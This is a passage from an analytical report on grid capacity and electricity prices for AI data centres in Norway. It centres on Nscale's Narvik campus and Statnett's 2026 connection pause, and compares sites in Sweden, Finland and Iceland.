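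Cold air helps because it can carry heat away for much of the year without energy-intensive chillers. Nscale also plans to cool the chips directly with liquid in a closed loop. The company believes its proposed seawater plant at Bjerkvik could cut electricity use considerably, according to *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann* (Seglsten, 2026). The pumps would use some power, so the net saving depends on how much other cooling the seawater replaces.

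Reusing the campus's waste heat could reduce electricity use elsewhere in the region, because many Norwegian buildings use electric heating. This would help most in winter. It would not reduce the campus's own electricity use, and the customers would have to be close enough to justify a heat pipe.

### New demand is using up the surplus

At full size, the campus would use about a fifth of the 8 TWh surplus that helps make power cheap in NO4. Melkøya, a gas-processing plant in Finnmark, would be an even larger new customer, because Equinor plans to run it on grid power instead of its own gas-fired power station. Statnett calculates that Melkøya and the Narvik data centre together will worsen the regional balance by 4.5 TWh a year, including the loss of Melkøya's power station. With no other changes, the surplus would fall to 3.5 TWh.

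The two projects could also reverse the flow of power around Narvik. Power now flows south from the area about 80% of the time, but Statnett expects it to flow north about 80% of the time in 2030.

The official forecasts point in the same direction:

| NO4 in a normal year | Surplus or deficit (−), TWh | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 to 9 | Statnett and NVE |
| 2030 | About half of today's 9 | NVE |
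| 2030, medium scenario | 5 | Statnett |
| 2040, medium scenario | 1 | Statnett |
| 2040, low and high scenarios | 3 and −2 | Statnett |
| All reserved demand built, little new generation | −8 | Statnett |

Statnett stresses that its scenarios, which come from an older analysis, illustrate a range and are not predictions. In its June 2026 letter, Statnett says that a much tighter balance by 2030 has become more likely, partly because new wind farms are taking longer than planned. The 5 TWh figure for 2030 therefore looks somewhat optimistic.

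The deficit of 8 TWh is an extreme case, because many projects with reserved grid capacity will never be built. In Statnett's simulation of this case, NO4 prices are well above those in Sweden and southern Norway. Such prices would discourage some new projects and push out some existing customers, which would limit the deficit.

If power prices rise, older local industries might leave before AI data centres do. If the price at Narvik doubled from the 46 øre of early 2026, the full campus would pay about €64 million more a year, which is only about 5% or 6% of its annual equipment cost. The same increase would probably hurt an aluminium smelter or a fish-processing plant much more. High prices may therefore damage older local industries while doing little to restrain AI projects, which gives local politicians a reason to ration grid capacity by other means.

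Nscale also wants much more power than Narvik will use. Viseth reports that the company has applied for 1,800 MW in total, all in Nordland, including up to 1,000 MW at Hemnes in the south of the county. If these sites used as much energy per megawatt as Narvik, they would consume 12.4 TWh a year, 1.5 times the region's whole surplus. Viseth considers it unrealistic that Nscale will get all the power it has applied for.

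New power stations will not replace the surplus quickly. Norway has added only about 0.6 TWh of annual production each year since 2022, and NVE expects most projects now awaiting permits to start after 2030. It expects the national surplus in a normal year to fall from 15 TWh to 4 TWh by 2030, with data centres using 8 TWh instead of 3. Some newer figures are more worrying. *Over halvparten av Norges kraftoverskudd kan gå til datasentre innen 2027* (Klassekampen, 2026) reports, from Statnett figures, that new data centres could take 60% of the national surplus by the end of 2027. *Datasentrene kan gi et stort strømunderskudd* (Håbrekke, 2026) reports that a forecast presented in September 2026 shows a much larger deficit than the previous year's forecast.

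Anders Strand Ryssdal of the consulting firm Thema expects northern prices to approach those in the rest of the Nordic region by 2030, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Ekspert*. They could still stay below Germany's, because NVE expects northern Sweden to keep a considerable surplus, and power from there can flow into northern Norway. If NO4 had paid the northernmost Swedish price in the first half of 2026, its average would have been about 58 øre instead of 46 øre, still little more than half the German price. That difference would cost Narvik about €17 million a year at full size. The extra cost would be much larger if the links to Sweden were full when northern Norway needed to import.

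### New lines and new price areas

Better transmission lines narrow the price gap between areas by raising prices where power is plentiful and lowering them where it is scarce. For example, a new line between Aurland and Sogndal opened in October 2025 and made it easier to send power between central and southern Norway. The price in central Norway rose from 14 øre in the second quarter of 2025 to 81 øre a year later. NVE says the line contributed to the increase, but central Norway's reservoirs also fell to their lowest level for the time of year in at least 20 years.

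New transmission lines, which Ryssdal says take 8 to 15 years to build, are unlikely to bring such a rapid change to northern Norway. Statnett is giving priority to a stronger link between Sweden and Helgeland, in southern Nordland, but in 2026 it had completed only an early study of the options. When the link opens, it will tend to raise prices in the north if the region still has a power surplus, but if the region has a deficit by then, it will lower prices by making imports easier.

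Statnett could change prices sooner by dividing NO4 in two, and is now studying this. A decision will come at the end of the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The main bottleneck inside NO4 is between Svartisen, a glacier in the middle of Nordland, and the Salten district to its north. A boundary there would put Narvik in the northern area. When power was short, Narvik would pay more than it does in a shared area, because the price would no longer reflect the spare hydropower south of the bottleneck. This would make Narvik's discount less dependable, but the higher northern prices would also draw more power across the bottleneck and make its supply more secure.

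### Dry years and cold, still weeks

Nearly all of NO4's power depends on the weather. In Statnett's models, annual production varies from 23 TWh in the driest year to 32 TWh in the wettest. At today's consumption, even the driest year would leave a surplus of about 3 TWh. Once Melkøya and Narvik are running as planned, the same dry year would leave a deficit of about 1.5 TWh, which the region would have to cover with imports.

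A dry year in the south does not necessarily affect the north. In August 2026, NO4's reservoirs were 90% full, compared with a normal 78%, while those in southwestern Norway were 48% full, compared with a normal 76%, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 32* (2026). This widened the northern discount. A dry year in the north with plenty of water elsewhere would shrink it, and the northern price would then depend on how much power the lines could bring in.

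Supply may be tight on some days even when there is enough water for the year. In cold, clear winter weather, heating demand peaks while wind power in Troms and Finnmark can fall to almost nothing. The region then depends on a few large hydropower stations, imports and customers willing to use less. Statnett is unsure that enough customers would cut back, because many large users have fixed their prices in advance or can afford to pay more.

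Statnett has simulated winters with different amounts of new demand north of Svartisen. With about 1,000 MW more than today, it found little need to disconnect customers for lack of power, although supply was very tight in some dry winters. With more than 1,400 MW extra, some demand went unserved for 7% to 8% of the winter on average, and for the whole winter in dry years. The simulations assume a planned device to control flows on the line to Finland, which Statnett does not expect before 2032, so supply would be tighter until then. A month without power would cost a large AI campus about as much as it saves from a year of cheap electricity.

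## How Norway hands out grid capacity, and the freeze of November 2026

Data centre developers in Norway have to apply for grid capacity. Statnett and the regional grid companies reserve it for applicants, and until November 2026 they did so without judging whether a data centre was more useful than a battery factory. Statnett told Argus, an energy news service, that it has to treat all sectors equally and that local grid companies must connect customers as long as this makes economic sense for society.

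Narvik got its 230 MW under this system. Other developers have applied for more capacity than the grid can supply, and in November 2026 Statnett and the government began to change the rules.

### From application to connection

A large project can go through six steps:

1. The developer applies to the grid company it wants to connect to. For a site that connects directly to the 420-kilovolt transmission grid, that is Statnett.
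2. The grid company tests whether the project is mature, meaning far enough along to deserve capacity.
3. If the grid has room, the developer gets a reservation. Statnett can also reserve capacity on a line it has not built yet, once it has chosen a concept and decided to start the project.
4. If the grid has no room, the mature project joins the capacity queue.
5. The grid company studies what would make room, applies for a licence and builds it. Customers may have to pay part of the cost.
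6. Statnett approves how the customer's equipment will work with the grid, and the grid company connects it.

A project that fits into the existing grid skips the queue and the reinforcement, which can save a decade or more.

The maturity test applies to projects above 5 MW. In July 2026 Statnett tightened it for projects of 100 MW or more. Under Statnett's *Modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW* (2026), the developer of such a project needs:

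- a site plan and a breakdown of what will use the power, and when
- ownership of the land, a lease, or an option at an agreed price (expropriation counts if it is likely)
- approval from the municipality to use the land for this purpose
- money for the current phase and a plan for financing the rest
- a timetable for using the full capacity within six years, or up to ten in special cases

The zoning requirement gives the local council an effective veto. Statnett does not accept land that the municipality has only set aside for business in its general plan, or land it is still rezoning.

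If a developer falls more than a year behind on something it controls, such as financing, Statnett starts a process that can cancel all or part of its reserved capacity. The limit is two years for delays from permits and appeals, and delays caused by the grid companies do not count. The developer can appeal to RME, the part of NVE that regulates the grid companies.

NVE's *Oversendelse av klage på RMEs vedtak av 19. desember 2025* concerns a customer that lost its reservation and has taken the case to the national energy appeals board. The customer argues that Statnett added new conditions to their agreement and then used them to cancel it, and that RME ignored the money the customer had already invested.

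Statnett decides whether the grid has room, NVE licenses new lines and supervises the grid companies, and the council decides what developers may build on the land. None of them has to decide how many data centres Norway should have. Critics in parliament raised that gap in late 2025, according to a minister's letter in Stortinget's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre*.

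### How the queue got so long

Developers pay no deposit or rent for a place in the queue. A company that wants one 200 MW campus but does not know which region will have room can apply in five places, adding 1,000 MW to the apparent demand. It also has good reason to apply early, because a reservation helps it attract lenders and customers. Land options and zoning cost money, but very little compared with a campus worth billions of dollars.

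Statnett's figures for data centres, published in Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, show the result:

| Data centre capacity in Norway, November 2026 | MW | Share of national peak |
|---|---|---|
| Connected and running | 800 | 3% |
| Reserved | 4,200 | 17% |
| In the capacity queue | 9,100 | 36% |
| Informal requests | 18,000 | 72% |
| National peak demand, all users | just over 25,000 | 100% |

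A few companies account for much of this interest. Nscale has applied for 1,800 MW, Google for 1,440 MW and the Norwegian data centre company Bulk for 1,120 MW. Their applications total 4,360 MW, more than five times the capacity of all data centres now running in Norway.

Nscale's applications equal about 7% of Norway's peak electricity demand. Their share of annual electricity consumption would be larger, because data centres draw power more steadily than the country as a whole, where many homes are heated with electricity. At Narvik's ratio, Nscale's sites would need 12.4 TWh a year, nearly 9% of Norwegian consumption.

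Hemnes accounts for up to 1,000 MW of Nscale's total and, by the same ratio, would use 6.9 TWh a year, most of northern Norway's present surplus. It is in Helgeland, south of the Svartisen bottleneck, where power is easier to get than around Narvik. But *Svarbrev* (2026), Statnett's June letter to RME, puts existing reservations in Helgeland at about 1,000 MW, with a large queue. The planned new line to Sweden would make room for about 700 MW more. Unless Nscale already holds a large share of the reserved capacity, Hemnes at full size would need more than the whole new line can provide. Statnett also expects Helgeland's surplus to disappear even if developers build only part of their plans there. Hemnes should therefore count for very little in an estimate of Norway's AI capacity before the 2030s.

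### How the government changed its mind

In June 2025 the government proposed a narrow exception to equal treatment that would let the authorities give certain electricity users priority for reasons of national security, according to *What is new in the Norwegian data centre sector?* (2025) by the law firm CMS. In a later note on the resulting provision, section 3-8 of the Energy Act, CMS reported the ministry's view that customers who lose their turn will have little right to compensation.

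Six members of parliament from the Socialist Left Party wanted to go much further. Their proposal in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* would create a national licensing system for data centres. Applicants would have to show that their project benefited society, disclose its owners and customers, and use its waste heat.

*Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene* (Breivik, 2026) points out that the governing Labour Party had long voted against such ideas. The government also told Argus that it had "no plans to move away from the current principles of neutrality". On 7 August 2026 it presented a large package to get power stations and lines built faster, including a two-year limit on NVE's handling of licence applications. A licensing system for large power users was "notably absent", according to *Government presents package of measures to speed up power and grid expansion* (2026), a note from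 the Norwegian law firm BAHR.

Three months later, on 9 November, energy minister Terje Aasland and digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen announced that the government would seek "controlled growth" of data centres. In *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026), the digitalisation ministry wrote that it aims to introduce a licensing scheme. Projects that benefit society would get priority. Tveitdal reports that the government may also ask developers to help pay for new power production.

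Statnett had announced its own pause about half an hour before the ministers spoke. The two measures have different purposes. Statnett wants to keep the grid stable while it writes new technical requirements for data centres (Teige, 2026, *Norway's Grid Hits Pause*). The government wants to choose which data centres get power, but it does not yet have a law for doing so.

### What the pause covers

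The pause lasts until 1 August 2027 at the latest, just under nine months. According to Enerdata's summary of Statnett's press release, Statnett has stopped new reservations for data centres, new approvals of how their equipment will work with the grid, and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid.

Every data centre in the queue therefore has to wait, as do some that already have a reservation, depending on how far the projects have progressed (Sævold, 2026, *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*). Of 24 reservations with a connection date before 1 August, only six can go ahead as normal (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*). The technology veteran Haakon Bryhni called the delay "an eternity in the AI industry".

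This weakens one of Norway's main selling points, because a reservation with a date was a developer's best evidence that power would arrive on time. Three quarters of the developers closest to connection have now learned that the date can change, even though they still hold the capacity.

### What it means for Narvik

Narvik still has its 230 MW reservation, but it isn't clear whether its first buildings, due in 2027, can connect on time. If their connection date falls before 1 August, Nscale will have to wait unless Narvik is among the six exempt reservations. A later date would put them outside that group of 24. If a delay left 100 MW of finished capacity idle, it would lose about $48 million of its value each month, by the five-year rule of thumb used earlier for equipment costs.

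Any expansion beyond 230 MW faces a separate and probably more serious obstacle. On 22 April 2026, more than six months before the national pause, Statnett stopped new capacity reservations for all users above 5 MW north of Svartisen (*Setter reservasjon av nettkapasitet for fremtidig industriforbruk nord for Svartisen på hold*, 2026). The area includes Ofoten, the district around Narvik.

The northern stop has no end date. Statnett plans to reassess it every year while it studies how to bring more power into the region. The extra 290 MW that Nscale hopes to get at Narvik could therefore remain blocked long after the national pause ends. In May, RME asked whether the stop was compatible with Statnett's duty to connect customers. Statnett replied in its June letter that it was, because it was still looking for ways to serve the queue. But it said queues would be "the new normal" and warned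 that it might seek an exemption for any demand it could not serve at a reasonable cost to society.

Nscale could also lose part of its 230 MW reservation if its own decisions put the later stages more than a year behind the timetable it gave Statnett. Up to 130 MW of the reservation has no building under contract yet. Under the stricter maturity rules, developers with reservations who plan to start after 2027 must send Statnett updated project documents by 31 December 2026. Nscale therefore urgently needs to find tenants and finance for the later stages.

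The reserved capacity may also come with conditions. Statnett has reserved about 1,150 MW for new users north of Svartisen, a fifth of it for Narvik. That total is slightly more than the 1,000 MW that the grid could handle in Statnett's winter simulations with little need to disconnect anyone. Statnett expects to make wide use of agreements that let it limit a customer's power, and is working on systems that would automatically disconnect some of the new users after a fault. But it thinks several of the projects with reserved capacity, especially those for hydrogen and ammonia, are unlikely to go ahead, which would leave more room for Narvik.

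Conditional power at Narvik would suit training better than the European cloud work that Microsoft has described. A training run can resume after an interruption if the operator regularly saves its progress, whereas a service with users waiting for answers needs spare capacity somewhere else.

### Is the demand real?

The data centre industry thinks much of the queue is speculative. Reynir Johannesson, head of the industry association Norsk datasenterindustri (NDI), complained that the government used the queue to justify its plans but proposed nothing to clear it. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), Johannesson said Poland had cut its queue by 90% within months by requiring applicants to put money down. In Stortinget's *Innst. 255 S*, members of parliament have proposed a similar measure for Norway, which would charge rent on reservations in the grid queue.

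The industry has been less supportive of some of Statnett's own efforts to weed out weak projects. When Statnett consulted on the stricter maturity test, NDI (2026) argued that developers should not have to prove full financing before they know their grid capacity, zoning, customers and costs. Lenders want to see a grid reservation before they commit money, so requiring full financing first would stop good projects along with bad ones. The final rules largely avoid this problem. A developer needs money only for the current phase until its final investment decision, when it must show that it can finance the whole project.

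Many respondents also wanted existing projects to keep their places in the queue, according to Statnett's *Oppsummering av høringsinnspill om strengere modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW*. Statnett gave those projects until July 2028 to get their zoning approved. This is fairer to developers who followed the old rules, but the stricter test will clear the queue slowly.

Forecasts partly support the industry's view. At NVE's assumed load factor of 70%, the 5,000 MW already running or reserved would use about 31 TWh a year. NVE expects Norwegian data centres to use only 8 TWh in 2030, and the consulting firm Thema expects 11 TWh. Both evidently think most of the reserved capacity will still be unused by then. Some of it will come into use later, but not all of it.

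But the forecasts are rising. Thema raised its figure from 9 TWh in July 2026, partly because it now expects developers to build more of the projects that have reserved grid capacity. Breivik notes that actual consumption nearly quadrupled, from 0.82 TWh in 2022 to 3.14 TWh in 2025.

Breivik, writing in Agenda Magasin, wants the government to use the pause to regulate data centres more strictly. Data centres account for just over 60% of the grid capacity requested in Norway. Breivik argues that Norway needs to electrify transport, industry and oil production to meet its climate targets, and that data centres are delaying this. Breivik concedes that some projects may be double-counted or never built, but considers this a side issue because international demand for data centres is so large.

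Which remedy would work depends on how much of the demand is speculative. A queue fee would remove applicants who have no real plan to build, but it would hardly deter a company with a site, a bank loan and Microsoft as a customer. Norway can solve much of its problem with deposits and deadlines if most of the demand is speculative, but if most of it is real, someone has to decide which applicants don't get capacity.

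Norway may need both a fee on the queue and a rent on reservations. The 4,200 MW already reserved would alone use about 26 TWh a year at a 70% load factor, compared with a national surplus of 15 TWh in a normal year. A fee on the queue would not reduce the reserved capacity, and a rent might do so only by driving out developers who were not going to build soon anyway.

Industry groups have a stronger argument about predictability. Øystein Eriksen Søreide, head of the technology business federation Abelia, told Digi.no that the measures threaten Norway's reputation as a safe place to invest, and objected particularly to retroactive rules. Johannesson warned that developers would build in other countries instead. Those with a choice of site may well do so, though other countries are also restricting access to their grids, including the one that offers Norway its closest model for ranking users.

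### Denmark's ranking law

Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, stopped new large connections after requests reached 60 GW, including 14 GW from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*. In a February 2026 memo, the Danish energy agency, Energistyrelsen (2026), judged that a well-planned temporary pause could be lawful, since it could help the grid companies meet their duties by giving them time to agree on common criteria.

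In August 2026 the Danish government introduced an emergency law to replace the first-come, first-served rule. The law lets the energy ministry decide who has priority and puts most data centres at the back of the queue, according to IENE's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026).

If 100 MW becomes available in an area where a data centre applied in January and a higher-ranked factory applied in June, the old rule gives the capacity to the data centre because it applied first. A ranking gives it to the factory, and the data centre can have whatever is left. If higher-ranked customers keep applying, the data centre may wait indefinitely, however mature its project is. The Danish climate and energy minister, Samira Nawa, told Datacenter Forum that the emergency plan would make better use of existing capacity but that Denmark also needs to build more grid and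 build it faster.

The Norwegian government is considering whether to follow Denmark and define by law which data centres count as socially useful. A ranking like Denmark's would have a much larger effect in Norway, because data centres make up over 60% of the requested capacity there, compared with less than a quarter in Denmark.

Norwegian ministers have not decided which data centres count as useful. Micaelsen said most people would agree that a data centre supporting health records or tax collection is useful and that one mining cryptocurrency is not. A commercial AI campus falls in between. The government has mentioned digital security, emergency preparedness and access to AI computing power as considerations, which gives Nscale a reason to keep its promise of priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. Johannesson doubts that politicians can make this distinction sensibly,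 and asks whether chat services would count as useful if telecoms do.

The government plans to present its definition in autumn 2027, after Statnett's pause is due to end, and Johannesson expects the licensing scheme to take years. Unless the government moves faster, Statnett will have to extend the pause or start reserving capacity again before it knows which data centres the government wants.

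## Sites in Sweden, Finland, Iceland and southern Norway

Norway's pause would matter less to AI developers if they could get the same power in a neighbouring country. Companies are planning very large campuses in Sweden, Finland and southern Norway, but many of these are at an earlier stage than Narvik. Narvik has a 230 MW grid reservation, a major customer and three buildings under construction, and its power is cheaper than at most of the other sites.

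### Southern Norway

Developers chose southern Norway for big data centres even though power there isn't cheap. In the southwest, the wholesale price averaged about 112 øre per kWh in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in Germany and well over twice the price at Narvik. Developers there get renewable power, good fibre links and shorter distances to European users.

Google is building a data center at Skien, southwest of Oslo. The first stage is 240 MW, and Viseth reports that Google already has 126 MW there. If that figure is its grid capacity, Google can power just over half of the first stage, and Statnett's pause on new reservations could delay the rest. Google will own the site and use it for its own services and cloud business, so the project, unlike Narvik, doesn't depend on a heavily indebted neocloud.

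The Norwegian company Bulk rents space to other companies at its campus near Vennesla, in the far south. Bulk has applied for 1,120 MW and wants more than half of it to go to a single data centre there, which would be larger than Narvik at its full planned 520 MW. The campus is better placed than Narvik to serve users abroad because it is close to Havfrue, a transatlantic data cable in which Bulk has a stake.

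The 150 MW data centre at Hamar, north of Oslo, serves TikTok, a subsidiary of the Chinese firm ByteDance. It has one and a half times the capacity now under construction at Narvik. TikTok uses it mainly to store European users' data, and US rules on Chinese users of advanced chips limit what else it could do there. But the case shows that an allied country may give scarce grid capacity to a Chinese-owned company. Under Norway's equal-treatment rule, an American AI developer had no better claim to the power than TikTok did.

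### Sweden

Sweden gets roughly 40% of its electricity from hydropower, 30% from nuclear and most of the rest from wind. The big rivers are in the north and most people live in the south, so power is usually cheapest in the north, as in Norway. But even in the northernmost price area, power cost about a quarter more than at Narvik in the first half of 2026. Tax widens the gap, because Sweden ended the reduced electricity tax for data centres in 2023 and its ordinary rate is several times Norway's.

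On 3 December 2026 Svenska kraftnät, the state agency that runs Sweden's transmission grid, paused new connection decisions for users of 50 MW or more until 30 June 2027. Data centre applications had risen steeply to nearly 8,000 MW, according to Land's *Svenska kraftnät pausar nya datacenter för att rädda elnätet*. The agency's director general, Maja Lundbäck, said that connecting more large users could raise prices and imports at the expense of existing households and companies.

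*Who gets paid while Sweden holds 2,750 MW?*, from the unsigned newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), gives the most detailed figures. About 2,750 MW of requests are on hold, and the pause could affect another 6,900 MW before it ends. Svenska kraftnät has already allotted 7,150 MW, nearly 30% of Sweden's peak demand, to new or expanding users due to start by 2035. Another 26,700 MW is in the queue, which is more than the country's peak demand.

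Sweden's pause is less strict than Norway's for developers who already hold capacity. Signed agreements and reservations remain valid, whereas Norway's pause also delays most of the projects closest to connection. Sweden's pause applies to all large users, including factories. A developer that adds enough new generation in the same area has a good chance of an exception, though Svenska kraftnät must still study the combined effect on the grid.

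Fossefall has secured 65 MW from the grid company Vattenfall Eldistribution for its planned AI data centre at Jokkmokk, in the far north, with the possibility of 135 MW more, according to Evertiq's *Fossefall tecknar nätanslutningsavtal för AI-fabrik i Jokkmokk* (2026). The news came three weeks before the pause, so the first 65 MW should be safe, but the other 135 MW may need a new decision. Fossefall plans to start construction in the second quarter of 2027, so the site is unlikely to have much capacity before 2028.

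Some Swedish plans are much larger. In June 2025 the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a 750 MW campus at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, but expected to spread its investment over 10 to 15 years. At Timrå, on the east coast, a landowner hopes that Google will build one of the world's largest AI data centres where a Chinese company had planned a factory for battery materials (Nohrstedt, 2026, *Efter stoppade anodfabriken*). Google has not committed to this. A site with power left over from a cancelled factory may be the fastest way to get a large grid connection in Sweden, since its new owner might not have to join the queue.

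Many of the applicants are less serious. In slides from a May meeting of the electricity industry (Svenska kraftnät, 2026), the grid company E.ON described its data centre enquiries as coming from site hunters who had no contracts and were too optimistic about timing. Data centres also face local resistance. Land reports that more than 5,000 people have signed a protest against one in Skellefteå.

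Sweden's grid connection rules will probably change again. The government asked Svenska kraftnät to redesign the connection process, and Svenska kraftnät's *Se över anslutningsprocessen till elsystemet och tillträdet till elmarknaden* examines how to steer large users to places where the power system can handle them. It proposes allocating capacity by zone, according to the summary in Flex's *Svk Anslutningsprocessen Rapport (2026)*. This could help AI developers, who can choose a location more freely than developers of mines or ports can.

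The government also dropped three planned power cables to other countries in June 2026, citing the direction of EU negotiations on grids, according to *Sverige skroter planer om nye utenlandskabler* (Sævold, 2026). Without the cables, Swedish power will tend to stay cheaper when it is plentiful, but Sweden will be able to import less when supply is short.

### Finland

Finland has much less hydropower than Norway or Sweden. Nuclear reactors generate about 40% of its electricity and wind about a quarter. The whole country is one price area, so the wholesale price is the same in the north as in the south. It averaged about €46 per MWh in 2024, roughly twice the price in northern Norway, and it swings from almost nothing in windy hours to very high in cold, still weather.

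Finland had about 450 MW of data centres installed in 2026, a little over half as much as Norway. In a study for the Finnish data centre industry, the research institute VTT expects 1,953 to 3,368 MW by 2030 (Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026)). To reach even the low figure, Finland would have to add about 375 MW a year, more than the first stage at Narvik. At the high figure and a 70% load factor, the data centres would use about 21 TWh a year, a quarter of Finland's present consumption.

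The forecast comes from an industry that wants to grow, but some large projects have moved past announcement. In September 2026 Google decided to invest in new data centres at Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala and to expand its existing one at Hamina. As at Skien, Google will be both owner and main user. Saarela (2026), in *Sähkön pitäisi riittää Suomessa datakeskuksille ainakin alkuun*, reports that Finland should have enough electricity at first, because new generation will probably come online before the largest users do.

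The largest Finnish project under way is at Forssa, in the south. Fully built, it could use about 8% of the electricity consumed in Finland, according to InternetUA's *У Фінляндії зростає критика дата-центрів через споживання електроенергії* (2026), citing the public broadcaster Yle. That would be about 6.6 TWh a year, or nearly 1 GW of capacity at Narvik's load factor. The town's manager says Fingrid, the national grid company, has given assurances that there will be enough power. If there is, Forssa is the best evidence that a Nordic site could reach a gigawatt, but only groundworks have begun.

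Other plans are less certain. Power Technology's *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland* (2026) reports that the data centre company Pure DC has announced a campus of more than 550 MW at Seinäjoki, in western Finland, for €1.5 billion. At the construction cost implied by VTT's forecast, about €11 million per megawatt, that would build only about 135 MW, so the sum probably covers a first phase. The Swedish company Helios plans a 500 MW site in Finland with its own solar plant and could start building in 2027, according to *Шведская компания Helios спланировала дата-центр на 500 МВт в Финляндии* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

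Fingrid has received preliminary data centre enquiries for 100 GW, six times Finland's peak demand (Kuikka, 2026, *Datakeskuksiin hurjat 100 GW:n alustavat kyselyt, paljastaa Fingrid Vaasassa*). Even VTT's high forecast for 2030 is about 3% of that 100 GW.

Municipalities, which control zoning and building permits, mostly welcome the projects. InternetUA reports that local leaders consider electricity prices someone else's responsibility. The head of Janakkala expects one data centre to bring in about €500,000 a year in property tax, plus rent for the land. Councils therefore get much of the benefit of approving a data centre, while any rise in electricity prices affects the whole country. Jussi Jyrinsalo of Fingrid has said prices could rise if developers build a large share of the planned data centres.

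In August 2026, *Datakeskuksia yritetään suitsia uusin keinoin, jottei sähkön hinta pomppaisi* (Rämö, 2026) described national politicians' new bills to rein in the boom. By October, Finland was dropping first-come, first-served connections and putting data centres of 10 MW or more at the back of the queue unless they generate local power, according to *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026). The value of that exception depends on what counts as local power. A solar plant like the one Helios plans would generate very little in a Finnish winter, when demand is highest.

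### Iceland

Iceland generates about 20 TWh of electricity a year, roughly 70% from hydropower and 30% from geothermal steam. Geothermal plants run steadily in all weather, which suits a data centre. Large users buy power on long contracts, so they avoid most of the price swings in mainland Europe. In recent years they have typically paid about $30 to $45 per MWh before transmission.

Iceland's small power system makes it hard to site a large AI campus there. The country has no power cable to anywhere else, and aluminium smelters already use most of its electricity. A 200 MW campus would need about 7% of national generation, and a 1 GW campus about a third. Either would probably have to wait for new power stations, which can take many years. In 2025, for example, Iceland's Supreme Court annulled the permit for Hvammsvirkjun, a planned 95 MW hydropower station.

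Icelandic data centres are already running, but they are much smaller than the campuses planned elsewhere, such as the one at Narvik. The two main operators, atNorth and Verne, have sites of tens of megawatts and rent space for AI and scientific computing. Verne's campus is on a former NATO base near Keflavík.

Iceland's grid is isolated, so it can't import power in a dry year. When reservoirs ran low in the winter of 2021–22, the state power company Landsvirkjun cut deliveries to smelters and data centres and turned away new cryptocurrency miners.

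### How soon, how large and how predictable

| Host | A new 200 MW data centre | 1 GW as a share of peak demand | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Norway | No new reservation until the pause ends, by 1 August 2027 | 4% | Pause for data centres; licensing scheme planned |
| Sweden | No connection decision before July 2027 without new local generation | 4% | Pause for all users of 50 MW or more |
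| Finland | Back of the queue without local power | 6% | New priority rules |
| Iceland | Probably needs new power stations | About 40% | Depends on available generation |

None of these countries offers a quick grid connection to a developer starting now. When the pauses end, Norway and Sweden will still have long queues, so a new 200 MW site there could easily take until the 2030s. Finland looks like the best prospect for a large connection before 2030, because VTT expects so much growth by then. But most of that capacity will probably go to companies such as Google that have already chosen sites and committed money.

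A gigawatt load is physically possible in Norway, Sweden and Finland. A whole country could manage it, but it would be heavy for one part of the grid, as Nscale's plans for Hemnes show. At Forssa, Fingrid has at least told the town that it can supply the power.

Policy has been unstable in all three mainland countries. In August 2026, Norway's digitalisation minister rejected a licensing scheme as bureaucratic and bad for investment, according to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). In November the government announced that it wanted one. Sweden has so far protected existing rights best, but *Ytterst viktigt med tydlighet när Svenska Kraftnät pausar elanslutningar*, a comment from the main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, accepts that Svenska Kraftnät's pause on grid connections may be necessary but calls it a harmful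 signal to investors.

### Would a refused project move next door?

Supporters of data centres often argue that refusing a project only sends it to a neighbour. Viseth describes a Hamar politician who voted for the TikTok site because it might otherwise have gone to nearby Raufoss and taken up just as much grid capacity. Nscale executive Stian Jenssen makes the same argument about countries, saying that if Norway doesn't use the capacity at Hemnes, Sweden may get the economic benefits.

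The argument works well for two towns on the same grid. Hamar would have given up tax revenue and jobs without freeing any capacity for other users in the region. Between countries, the argument depends on the neighbour having capacity to offer, and in 2026 Norway's neighbours restricted data centres at nearly the same time. Sweden announced its pause 24 days after Norway's, Denmark had already moved most data centres to the back of its queue, and Finland was taking similar steps.

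Some countries further away are no easier places to build. Tu.no reports that since December 2025 Ireland has required large new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to their maximum draw, and to support enough new renewable power to cover 80% of their annual use. The Netherlands allows new hyperscale data centres, the largest type, in only two areas.

The Swedish company Helios plans to build in Finland, but it announced that plan months before the Swedish pause, so a refusal at home is an unlikely reason. Swedish advocates have noticed Finland's lead, and Brattström's *Bygg 100 datacenter nästa år, Bohlin!*, an editorial from the free-market think tank Timbro, urges Sweden to copy Finland on twice the scale. But governments mostly tightened their rules in 2026 rather than competing to loosen them, so fear of losing projects was not decisive.

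The size of the queues also suggests that many developers apply in several places from the start. If so, a company refused in Norway becomes more likely to build at a site it was already considering in Finland or Texas. The Norwegian municipality loses tax revenue it wanted, but the refusal doesn't add a new project to the other site's queue. A developer that has already put up buildings, as Nscale has at Narvik, can't easily leave.

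If Nscale moved its Hemnes project to Sweden, Norway would keep the grid capacity in Helgeland for other users but might still lose some of its cheap power. Northern Norway and northern Sweden trade electricity, so a gigawatt campus on the Swedish side would tend to raise prices at Narvik.

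## The United Kingdom: an ally without cheap power

The United Kingdom has independent courts, belongs to NATO and shares intelligence closely with the United States. Its government also wants data centres. In early November 2026, as Norway prepared to announce its pause, the UK growth minister said building would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

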